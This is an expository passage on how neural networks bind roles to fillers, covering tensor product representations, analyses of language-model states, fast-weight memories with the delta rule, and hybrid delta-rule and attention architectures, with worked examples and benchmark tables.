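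The drawback is that unbinding is no longer exact. In the worked example, cats ⊙ agent is (1,0) and dogs ⊙ patient is (0,−1), which add up to (1,−1). Multiplying by a role a second time undoes the binding when the role's components are all 1 or −1. Multiplying the sum by the agent role gives (1,−1), which is cats (1,0) plus an error of (0,−1), and is closer to cats than to dogs. Multiplying the sum by the patient role gives (1,1), which is equally close to cats and dogs.

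Longer vectors make such ties rare. Suppose fillers and roles have n random components, each 1 or −1, and the network stores m pairs. After unbinding, the dot product of the result with the correct filler is n plus noise with a standard deviation of √((m−1)n). For n = 1,000, this standard deviation is about 95 with ten pairs and about 315 with 100. An exact tensor product for ten pairs would need at least 10,000 numbers instead of 1,000.

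These systems remove the noise by comparing the result with a list of known fillers and picking the nearest. But a new filler such as "blicket" isn't on the list, so the system has only a noisy version of it.

### Finding roles and fillers in raw input

In Smolensky's method, the designer supplies both the decomposition and the vectors, so someone has to decide that "cats" is the agent before the algebra starts. In "the dogs were chased by the cats", the agent comes last, and a network has to work that out from the words. Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, identify this reliance on the designer as a drawback. They built a recurrent network that learns the decomposition and the vectors from question-answering examples.

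Their network reads a short story one sentence at a time. Small subnetworks turn each sentence into vectors for entities and relations. For "Mary went to the kitchen", these could represent Mary, is-at and kitchen. The network takes the outer product of the three vectors, which is a three-dimensional array of numbers, and adds it to a memory that it keeps updating, a form of fast weights. To answer "Where is Mary?", it extracts vectors for Mary and the relation from the question and uses them to retrieve the vector for kitchen from memory, a step called unbinding. It can use the result in a second and third lookup to follow a short chain of facts.

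Including the relation as a factor also handles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". The sum John ⊗ loves ⊗ Mary + Bill ⊗ hates ⊗ Sally changes if Mary and Sally are exchanged, and unbinding it with John and loves returns Mary.

On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, the network had an error rate of 1.34% when trained on all the tasks together, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Schlag and Schmidhuber caution that some of the comparison models read word by word, which is harder. The learned entity vectors for one task formed four nearly orthogonal clusters, one for each person or object acting in the stories. The vectors for places were less clearly separated, with the kitchen and bathroom in one cluster and the garden and hallway in another.

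To test new combinations of names and tasks, they added five names to the stories. One name appeared in the training stories for all eight tasks used in this test, and the others appeared in those for six, four, two and one. They then tested every name on every task and reported high accuracy on the name-task pairs left out of training.

Park, Choi and Lee (2024) later reported less favourable results in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*. They moved names between bAbI tasks so that each task's test stories contained names absent from its training stories. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. Transformer-XL is a transformer that carries a memory from one stretch of text to the next, and Fast Weight Memory combines an LSTM with a tensor memory.

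| Network | Familiar names | Names from other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer-XL | 3.71 | 8.72 |
| Third-order tensor network | 0.79 | 8.74 |
| Third-order tensor network with iterative decomposition | 0.69 | 5.61 |
| Fast Weight Memory | 0.79 | 2.85 |
| Fast Weight Memory with iterative decomposition | 0.45 | 1.21 |

Schlag and Schmidhuber's network did far better than the transformer on familiar names but no better on names moved to new roles. A tensor memory can bind any vector to any role, so the extra errors on moved names probably come from the step that produces the vectors.

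Iterative decomposition is meant to improve that step with attention. The network first estimates a vector for each role and filler from the whole sentence. It then computes attention weights between these vectors and the words. The softmax runs over the roles and fillers instead of over the words, so when one vector gets more of a word's weight, the others get less. The network uses these weights to update each vector from the words, and can repeat the process. Each vector keeps a fixed place in the tensor formula, so roles and fillers don't get mixed up.

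Park and colleagues also examined the vectors, using a simpler task in which the network memorises pairs of words and then recalls one word from the other. Some first words appeared with one set of partners in training and another set at test. Without iterative decomposition, Fast Weight Memory gave different first words overlapping role vectors, and its unbinding vectors matched the stored roles poorly. With iterative decomposition, the roles were nearly orthogonal and the unbinding vectors matched them. The algebra requires both conditions for exact unbinding, so the result supports their diagnosis. Accuracy was also higher with iterative decomposition, especially when training contained few combinations.

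The gains were uneven on other tasks. In a test about pictures of simple shapes, adding the module to a linear transformer, whose attention has no softmax, raised accuracy from 69.3% to 98.9% on questions about one object. Accuracy rose much less on questions about two objects (from 75.5% to 78.6%) and three objects (from 56.4% to 63.7%), although binding should matter most for relations between objects. In a language-modelling test on Wikipedia articles, the module lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by only about 1%.

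### A transformer with role vectors

Standard attention retrieves a filler without recording what it is a filler of. *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose the position of a attends to b, the position of c attends to d, and a later position e then attends equally to a and c. In a simplified transformer with nothing between its attention layers, e receives half of a + c + M(b) + M(d), multiplied by a further matrix, where M is the matrix that the first layer applies to what it retrieves. If a had attended to d and c to b, the sum would be the same.

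In the TP-Transformer, each head computes a role vector for every position, alongside the usual query, key and value vectors. The head multiplies the average it retrieves for a position by that position's role vector, component by component. The sum becomes a + c + M(b ⊙ r_a) + M(d ⊙ r_c), which changes if b and d swap places. This componentwise product is the diagonal of the full outer product, which would have needed too much computation. With 64 components per head, the outer product has 4,096 numbers and the diagonal has 64.

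A real transformer has several heads and non-linear layers between its attention layers, so it can avoid the ambiguity in other ways. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that a transformer would learn a clean separation. They trained both kinds of network on 56 types of school and university mathematics problems, and tested them on new problems of the same difficulty and on problems beyond the training range.

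| Network | Weights (millions) | Same range (%) | Beyond the range (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | 44.2 | 79.54 | 53.28 |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 | 81.92 | 54.67 |
| TP-Transformer, version B | 43.0 | 80.52 | 52.04 |
| TP-Transformer, version C | 30.0 | 79.02 | 54.71 |

The full model set a record, but it also had more weights than the standard transformer. Version B, the closest match in size, scored a point higher than the standard transformer on familiar problems and more than a point lower on problems beyond the training range. Version C did as well as the standard transformer with a third fewer weights, so the role vectors may let a network use fewer weights, but there is little sign that they make it generalise better. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much larger difference on mixed arithmetic, about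 83% for its TP-Transformer against 61% for its standard transformer, but the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the standard transformer for 700,000.

The learned roles were interpretable. When Schlag and colleagues grouped one attention head's role vectors by similarity, digits in numerators and denominators fell into separate groups. When one fraction was divided by another, the second fraction's denominator was grouped with the numerators, which is where it ends up when the division is rewritten as multiplication.

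### Tensor products in ordinary networks

If networks need this format, training might produce it without a designer's help. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), using recurrent networks that read up to six digits into one vector and then generated an answer from it.

Their method starts with a guess about the roles. A digit's role might be its position from the left, from the right, or both (a "bidirectional" role). In a "bag of words", every digit has the same role. They then fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) to the network's vectors, choosing the filler vectors, the role vectors and the matrix W to minimize the error. Finally, they replace the network's vector with the formula's and pass it to the part of the network that writes the answer. Substitution accuracy is the share of answers that are still right.

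| Task | From the left | From the right | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate between the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The pattern fits the tasks, since reversal depends on position from the right, alternation on both positions, and sorting on neither. The results also show that the method can fail, which matters because a formula with enough free parameters might fit anything. A network that read and wrote in both directions matched none of the guesses, although it had also learned its task less well. Structured roles described four networks trained on real sentences only slightly better than a bag of words did. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks' training tasks didn't depend much on sentence structure.

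Language models have been under much more pressure to learn structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) applied the method, now called DISCOVER, to seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They analysed each model's state at the full stop after a sentence, by which point the model can have gathered information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this state, then gave it the formula's version of the state instead. For sentences such as "the spy helped the poet", when the formula used subject, verb and object roles, the decoder reconstructed the sentences perfectly for every model.

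On more complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the formula than with the real states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy was 71% with the real states and 96% with the formula. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states contain a noisy version of the structure, while the formula gives a clean one. Roles based on word order also worked much better here than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to store something closer to a numbered list of words than to a parse.

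Because a separate decoder can use information that the model itself ignores, a second experiment replaced GPT-OSS's own states for the variable part of the input, in every layer, and let the model answer. The six tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms, running short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy with the replaced states was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's normal accuracy. The best roles were specific to the task, and each token's state had to include the earlier tokens as well as that token.

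The formula also allows precise edits. For example, one edit changes the third letter of a list from Z to U by subtracting the vector for Z in third position and adding the vector for U in that position. Across 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, the answer changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a letter from one list variable to another in Python worked 95.0% of the time.

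When the edit replaced a filler, changing only that token's state was almost as effective as changing all the states that involve it. When the edit changed a role, changing only the one state was much less effective. GPT-OSS appears to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about its role over later tokens.

McCoy and colleagues take the imperfect success rate as evidence that the network approximates a symbol system without fully implementing one, which would place it between the two options in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. But an imperfect formula would also cause some edits to fail, so the success rate doesn't show how closely the network itself follows symbolic rules.

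### Atomic pairs and held-out pairs

A good fit doesn't prove that a network combines fillers with roles. The network might have learned unrelated vectors for "cats as agent" and "cats as patient", and the formula could still match both. This could happen in Zhang and McCoy's study of language models, which used 82 fillers (77 nouns and five verbs) and filler vectors with at least 128 components. Because there are more components than fillers, the filler vectors can all be linearly independent, and so can the three role vectors. Every filler–role product is then linearly independent of the others, and W can map each one to any vector. The fit therefore tests whether the state is a sum with one term per role, but not whether the two terms for "cats" have anything in common.

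McCoy and colleagues test for this possibility by holding out pairs. They fit the formula to examples in which, say, C never appears in third position, although it appears elsewhere and other letters appear third. If the network has separate vectors for each pair, the vector for C in third position cannot be inferred from those examples. The best strategy for a sequence with n held-out pairs would then be to place the n remaining letters at random, which is right one time in n!, or one time in six for three letters.

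The formula scored well above this for almost all the networks, including the full-stop states of all seven language models. The exceptions were a transformer trained on the alternation task and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. This test gives better evidence for binding than the fits or the edits, because it requires the vector for a new pair to follow from the vectors for its parts. It also needed a form of regularisation that discourages the formula from using more components than necessary.

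Zhang and McCoy report a smaller test of the same kind, which also succeeded, but their main evidence is that one fitted formula can reproduce the results of several standard methods. One of these methods is the interchange intervention, which they call activation patching. They gave a model a sentence such as "the actor will see the student" followed by its passive with the last word missing, then replaced one internal state with the state from a sentence with "the linguist" as its subject. Adding the difference between the two subjects, as calculated from the formula, had almost the same effect as using the real state, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions in three language models. But only the subject changed, so separate vectors for "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" would predict the same effect.

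### Loose fits and hand-picked roles

Zhang and McCoy also measured R², the share of the variation in the states that the formula captures. It was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models, which are trained to summarise a text in one vector. For three language models, it was 0.74 (GPT-OSS), 0.71 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.64 (OLMo-2-13B). They suggest that the language models score lower because they were not trained to summarise a sentence in the state at its full stop.

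Every test sentence had the form "the linguist will see the chef", and only three words varied, so the state depends on those words alone. A sum of three separate terms, one for each word, leaves between 26% and 36% of the variation in these language models unexplained. Apart from imperfections in the fit, this remainder must depend on particular combinations of words, such as a linguist seeing a chef. A strict tensor product representation would leave no such remainder.

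The part of the representation that the formula misses may not matter for behaviour. In one of their recurrent networks, which reversed sequences, R² was only 0.83 but substitution accuracy was 100%, so the missing part had no effect on the answers. Zhang and McCoy don't report substitution accuracy for the language models, although GPT-OSS's small losses in McCoy and colleagues' experiment suggest that the missing part may not matter there either.

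The researchers also chose the roles by hand. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a procedure for each task that labelled every token, for example as the second letter in the list assigned to x. These labels already contain much of the structure that the model has to find. However, not all labels work, which weakens this objection. In the letter tasks, 21 bidirectional roles consistently fitted better than 729 roles that recorded each letter's neighbours. A successful scheme still shows only that its roles are sufficient, because the network may use fewer distinctions than the scheme provides.

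A good fit also does not distinguish the tensor product from related codes. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of their formula, because W can compress the tensor product. Their evidence therefore supports a family of codes that multiply roles by fillers and add the results.

They don't claim that networks compute outer products, and they leave open how the format arises. It could arise through the copying step in attention. For a fixed role r, W(f ⊗ r) is linear in f, so it equals A_r f for some matrix A_r. Wattenberg and Viégas write the state at a token as tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁, and the matrix A therefore serves the same function as a role vector. An attention head that copies "Ann" to the position of "pie" through its own matrix binds Ann to a role in this sense, without multiplying two activations together.

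A network might learn vectors in this format for every combination in its training data and still have no reliable way to produce the vector for a new combination. McCoy and colleagues held pairs out of the data used to fit the formula, but not out of the networks' training data. They cite earlier experiments in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

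## Fast weights

A network can also build a tensor product memory while it reads. The memory is a matrix of fast weights, which stores the current bindings and changes as the network processes an input. The network's trained weights, called slow weights, stay fixed and encode how to bind. When the network reads `x = 3`, the slow weights produce a key vector for x and a value vector for 3, and the network adds their outer product to the matrix. The network can later retrieve the vector for 3 by multiplying the matrix by the key for x.

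*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the idea to von der Malsburg, who proposed in 1981 that a connection's effective strength combines a slowly changing part with a part that changes quickly with the context. Schmidhuber's networks of 1991 and 1992 learned to make these quick changes themselves. In his outer-product design, a slow network turns each input into two vectors, a key and a value, and adds their outer product to the weight matrix of a second, fast network, which then processes the input. Training backpropagates the error through these updates, so the slow network learns what to store and under which key. Jimmy Ba and colleagues returned to fast weights in 2016 and pointed out a relation to attention.

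The third premise in the case for dynamic binding is that fixed wiring can't select what fills a rule's argument. This premise doesn't apply to fast weights, because they are wiring that each input changes.

### Attention without softmax

Suppose the columns of K and V hold the key and value vectors of all the tokens so far. Leaving out the division by √d, attention returns V softmax(Kᵀq) for a query q. Without softmax, the output is V(Kᵀq), and moving the brackets doesn't change the result:

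V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The left-hand side compares the query with every stored key. The right-hand side first sums the outer products into a matrix W = VKᵀ, and the network can then discard the individual keys. Each token adds one term, so Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ. Schlag and colleagues point out that this update is the fast-weight write from the 1990s, apart from an activation function and the separate query.

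Linear transformers use a version that stays closer to softmax. They replace exp(k·q) with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a function that makes every component of a vector positive. The same rearrangement works, and a running total of the φ(k) vectors provides the denominator that makes the weights add up to 1. They are called "linear" because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

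A fast-weight layer's memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one standard attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters stores 512 MiB of key and value vectors for a text of about 32,000 tokens, or 128 MiB if heads share these vectors. The fast-weight layer in their own model stores about 1 MiB.

Removing softmax makes the lookup less selective. If a query matches the right key with a score of 1 and a wrong key with 0.6, attention without softmax returns the right value vector plus 0.6 of the wrong one. Softmax can suppress the wrong one if the network scales up the scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

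Like attention, fast weights usually need an earlier copying step to bind neighbouring tokens, because a layer takes the key and the value vector from the same position. Many recent models put a short convolution before the write, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) instead store each token's value vector under the previous token's key. They do this to make the memory's task match next-token prediction, but it also lets a single layer bind neighbouring tokens.

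### Interference and the delta rule

Let the key for x be (1,0) and the key for y be (0.6,0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number, so that the matrix has one row. Storing x = 3 and y = 5 by addition gives

W = 3(1,0) + 5(0.6,0.8) = (6,4)

Reading x returns 6 instead of 3, because 0.6 of y's value leaks in. Reading y returns 6.8 instead of 5.

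Addition also fails when a variable changes. If an otherwise empty memory stores x = 3 and then x = 7, the matrix is 3(1,0) + 7(1,0) = (10,0), so reading x returns 10, and no query can separate the two values. Attention keeps the assignments as separate entries, so a cue about recency can favour the later one.

Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Before writing, the network reads what the matrix already returns for the key, and then stores only the difference:

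W_new = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here Wk is the value the matrix currently returns, and β is a write strength between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input. With x = 3 in memory, the assignment x = 7 gives a difference of 4. If β = 1, the new matrix is (3,0) + 4(1,0) = (7,0), and reading x returns 7. If β = 0.5, reading x returns 5, halfway between the old and new values.

"Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers" tested overwriting by giving small networks sequences of 40 key-value pairs that used only 20 different keys and values, then asking for the latest value of one key. The additive rule failed, and the paper's delta rule did better than the other rules tested.

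The delta rule does not remove interference between overlapping keys. The table follows the first example with β = 1.

| Write | Matrix | x reads | y reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 |
| y = 5 | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| x = 3 again | (3, 2.56) | 3 | 3.85 |
| y = 5 again | (3.69, 3.48) | 3.69 | 5 |

After both pairs are in memory, reading x still returns 4.92. The memory always returns the latest binding correctly, and the error falls on the older one. Each further round of writing both pairs shrinks the error in x to 36% of its previous size, and the matrix approaches (3,4), which returns both values exactly. These extra rounds require a text to state every fact several times, which most texts don't do.

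The repeated rounds work because the delta rule is a form of learning. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang et al., 2024) explains that each write is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Wk − v‖². The matrix is in effect a small model that trains on the text as it goes, with one example and one step per token.

A network could instead compute the best matrix for all the pairs at once. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) does this with recursive least squares, which needs a second matrix to track how the keys overlap. The paper uses this method to store the outputs of a network's successive layers, which the network has to compute in order anyway. Recursive least squares is hard to run in parallel over the tokens of a text, so models that store tokens use approximations such as the delta rule.

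*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller correction, adjusting only the strength of the association between a key and the value vector being written. This changes the strength of another stored pair only if both the keys and the value vectors overlap. However, it doesn't make retrieval exact. If x's value vector is jam, y's is pie, and the two are orthogonal, reading x still returns jam plus 0.6 of pie. Writing a new, orthogonal value under the same key also leaves the old one in place, so reassigning a variable requires a separate way to erase the old value.

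Several architectures let the whole memory fade for this reason. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before each delta-rule write. If that number is 0.99 at every token, a binding loses about 63% of its strength over 100 tokens. Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as a finer-grained version, uses a separate number for each component of the keys, so some components can keep their contents while others fade. Fading makes room for new bindings, but it also weakens old ones that the model may need later.

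### How many pairs fit

Like role vectors, keys must be linearly independent for exact retrieval, so a matrix with d-dimensional keys can hold at most d pairs that can be retrieved exactly. Additive writing also requires the keys to be orthogonal, but a better writing rule does not, as the matrix (3,4) shows.

In two dimensions, a third key such as z = (0.8, 0.6) is a weighted sum of the keys for x and y, so the matrix must return the same weighted sum of their values. The only matrix that returns 3 for x and 5 for y is (3, 4), and it returns 4.8 for z, regardless of the value assigned to z in the text.

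Softmax attention can separate all three keys, because a key of length 1 has a larger dot product with itself than with any other key of length 1. It needs large scores when keys are close. The dot product of z and y is 0.96, for example, so the network has to multiply the scores by about 55 to put 90% of the weight on the right key. It also has to store every pair, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

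Schlag and colleagues measured the limit by training networks to memorise between 20 and 600 pairs, each with a different key. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When φ expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began when the number of pairs was close to the number of dimensions. Softmax attention did best, although it was hard to train fully with more than 500 keys.

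The limit applies to exact retrieval from one matrix. A model has many matrices because each layer has several heads, and it can often tolerate some noise if it only needs to identify the nearest of a set of known fillers. In Schlag and colleagues' language models, each head had only 16 or 32 key dimensions for a context of 256 or 384 words. The table gives the models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles; lower is better.

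| Network | 40 million weights | 90 million weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear transformer, additive writing | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear transformer, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed two-thirds of the gap to the transformer at the smaller size and a little under half at the larger. It helped far more when the networks carried their memory through whole articles. Additive writing failed there, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. Transformer-XL reached 30.1 with about eight times as much memory and 25.5 with 48 times as much.

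### Recall and copying

Copying is a simple way to expose a limited memory. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b states, so it can't distinguish all strings longer than b bits, and a network can't copy them all from it. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent models struggled to copy and recall tokens. They also cite an argument that recall explains most of the gap between linear recurrent networks and transformers in language modelling.

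They also trained a transformer, a delta-rule network and a hybrid of the two on short pieces of code in a controlled comparison. In the recall task, a program defines a list of bits and then looks one up, as in `bits[36]`. The transformer was nearly perfect at every length and the hybrid was perfect. The delta-rule network got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, compared with about 50% for guessing.

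Yang and colleagues obtained better results for the delta rule. Schlag and colleagues' training method had processed tokens one at a time, because each write depends on what the matrix already contains. Yang and colleagues found a way to process them in chunks, which made it practical to train a delta-rule model, DeltaNet, with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On a test of recalling several values from a list of many key-value pairs, a small DeltaNet had perfect accuracy even in the hardest setting.

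On another set of artificial tasks, DeltaNet scored 100% on recall, recall with noise, and copying selected tokens. A transformer scored 94.1%, 86.8% and 99.6% on these tasks, although those figures came from an earlier paper. DeltaNet did worse than the transformer on compression (42.2% against 51.6%) and much worse on memorisation (52.8% against 85.2%).

Its perfect recall did not extend to real documents. The table shows how accurately the 1.3-billion-parameter models extracted facts from web pages and from PDFs, and answered questions about a passage. Mamba is a recurrent model whose memory fades by an amount that depends on the input, but it doesn't use the delta rule.

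| Network | Web pages | PDFs | Passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 66.6 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| Mamba | 41.4 | 6.2 | 35.2 |
| DeltaNet | 49.5 | 17.2 | 37.4 |
| DeltaNet with two attention layers | 71.0 | 29.8 | 43.0 |

DeltaNet beat Mamba on all three, but the transformer was well ahead at extracting facts, which depends most on finding one detail among many. With two of its layers replaced by attention, DeltaNet overtook the transformer. A model may therefore need exact lookup in only a few layers.

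Both the writing rule and the size of the memory mattered. Among models with 340 million parameters and the same amount of memory, DeltaNet extracted facts better than gated linear attention (GLA), which combines additive writing with fading. Among the larger models, GLA had twice as much memory as DeltaNet and did better. Removing the short convolution reduced the smaller DeltaNet's accuracy on PDFs from 12.8% to 4.5%, which is consistent with the convolution doing some of the copying that brings a key and its value together.

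*Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, October 2026) examined recall from a fixed-size matrix in more detail. Larson trained a small DeltaNet variant on sequences that linked 32 tokens in a random cycle, so that each token was the key for the next one. Every sequence had a new cycle, so the network could not rely on answers memorised in training. Its two blocks each had a 64 × 64 matrix, together taking up 32 KiB.

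The network chose the right token out of the 32 in 99.95% of cases, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% when filler stretched the text to 1,798 tokens. Erasing the first block's matrix just before the question reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less, compared with the 3.1% expected by chance. Erasing the second block's matrix made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the answers came from bindings in the first block's matrix.

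The study provides less evidence about capacity. Accuracy was at chance with 48 pairs, but that network had trained for 5,000 steps instead of 20,000, so it may have failed because it had too little training. Both 32 and 48 are also below the limit of 64 for keys with 64 dimensions. The design helped keep the keys distinct, because each key was a blend of a learned vector and a fixed random vector for its token, with more weight on the random one.

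The study also does not show that fast weights are more efficient than attention. Its transformer stayed near chance in all 11 configurations Larson tried, including one with 44.6 million parameters, about three times as many as the DeltaNet variant. Two-layer transformers can learn closely related tasks, such as the induction-head task, so the failure probably reflects the training procedure rather than a limit of attention.

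### Tracking states that change

Fast weights have the advantage when a text keeps updating its variables. Suppose a program sets five variables and then swaps pairs of them many times with lines such as `a, b = b, a`. Finding the final value of `a` requires applying every swap in order. This is an example of state tracking, as is following a chess game from a list of moves.

A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. If it used one layer for each swap, a longer program would need more layers. Merrill and colleagues explain the difficulty with two classes of problem. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Tracking swaps among five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes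 differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can track swaps in programs of every length.

Additive fast weights don't help, because a sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, whereas the order of swaps matters. The delta rule can help, because each write also changes what is already in the matrix. The part of the update that acts on the old contents is

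W_new = W(I − βkkᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Let a have the key (1,0) and b the key (0,1), and let W = (3,5), so that a = 3 and b = 5. Choose k = (1,−1)/√2, which points along the difference between the two keys. With β = 1, the new matrix is (4,4), so both variables hold the average and the original values are lost. With β = 2, it is (5,3), and the variables have swapped values.

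The swap never reads out a value, so it works for any fillers, including ones new to the network. It is a rule over variables in Marcus's sense. However, it needs a write strength above 1, which the original delta rule doesn't allow. The stronger write gives the matrix I − βkkᵀ a negative eigenvalue, so the matrix reverses the direction of some vectors.

Merrill and colleagues tested this with code. As the number of updates grew, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while the delta-rule network and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect up to 128 updates. With write strengths limited to 1, the delta-rule network scored 22% at 128 updates and the hybrid scored 36%. Guessing among the five possible values would score 20%. The training programs included checks that revealed intermediate values, so the networks didn't have to learn from final answers alone.

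A harder task combined tracking with recall. Each variable held a position in a long list of bits, the program swapped these positions between variables, and the model had to output the bit that a variable now pointed to. The hybrid was essentially perfect, while the transformer and the delta-rule network both got worse as the programs grew. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length. It can track the swaps with delta-rule layers and then look up the bit with attention, or look up all five bits first and then track the swaps. A recurrent network alone can't solve it because its memory is too small to hold the list, and a transformer alone can't if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

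These results concern networks that answer immediately. A language model can also write down the value of each variable after every step, which turns a long calculation into many short ones. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) argues that hybrids can do this with less writing. Its lower bounds for transformers don't depend on an unproven conjecture. The advantage of fast weights may therefore often be that they reduce the amount of writing needed, since a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can still reach the answer.

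### Hybrid models

Several leading open-weight models now combine delta-rule layers with attention, usually with about three delta-rule layers for each attention layer.

| Model | Year | Delta-rule layers | Delta-rule to attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | Kimi Delta Attention | 3:1 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 45:15 |
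| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, stronger writes | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 69:24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 69:24 |

The largest Qwen3.5 model uses 128-dimensional keys, so each matrix can hold at most 128 exactly separable pairs. The small version, with 4 billion parameters, has the same three-to-one layout. Kimi (2026) announced K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the next best open-weight model at the time scored 51.1.

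K3.1 Pro followed in November. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it kept all 69 delta-rule layers but changed the 24 attention layers to sparse attention, in which each query reads only selected positions. Every major Chinese laboratory has its own approach to attention, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*.

The success of these models doesn't show how much the delta rule contributed. Kimi reports that K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor K2, but this figure covers all the changes to the architecture, data and training. *Kimi Linear* is more informative because it compares architectures under matched conditions, with training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens. It describes its hybrid as the first to outperform full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

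Merrill and colleagues give the most detailed comparison. They trained networks of seven sizes on the same data and changed only the architecture. The table shows results for the largest networks, which have about 1 billion parameters. The score is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text from a set of benchmarks, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- |
| Attention only | 0.682 |
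| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention, 1:1 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention, 3:1 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention, 7:1 | 0.675 |
| Mamba-2 and attention, 3:1 | 0.698 |

The three-to-one hybrid was best, but the differences among the Gated DeltaNet networks were small. Spreading the attention layers evenly worked slightly better than grouping them in the middle (0.669 against 0.672). The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the ratio, since the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than attention alone at this size.

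Other studies give a less clear ranking. *Linear Attention Architectures* compared variants with 350 million parameters and found the lowest validation loss in a hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested models of a similar size on short reasoning questions. Delta-rule models averaged about 44%, while the best model, which used a different recurrent layer called HGRN2, averaged 45.6%. Those questions require little recall from a long text, so they are a weak test of memory.

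At full scale, Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long texts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, while the transformer scored 70.9. Part of that gain came from a different way of handling token positions. With the transformer's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, and on texts of 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower than the transformer (92.8 against 95.8).

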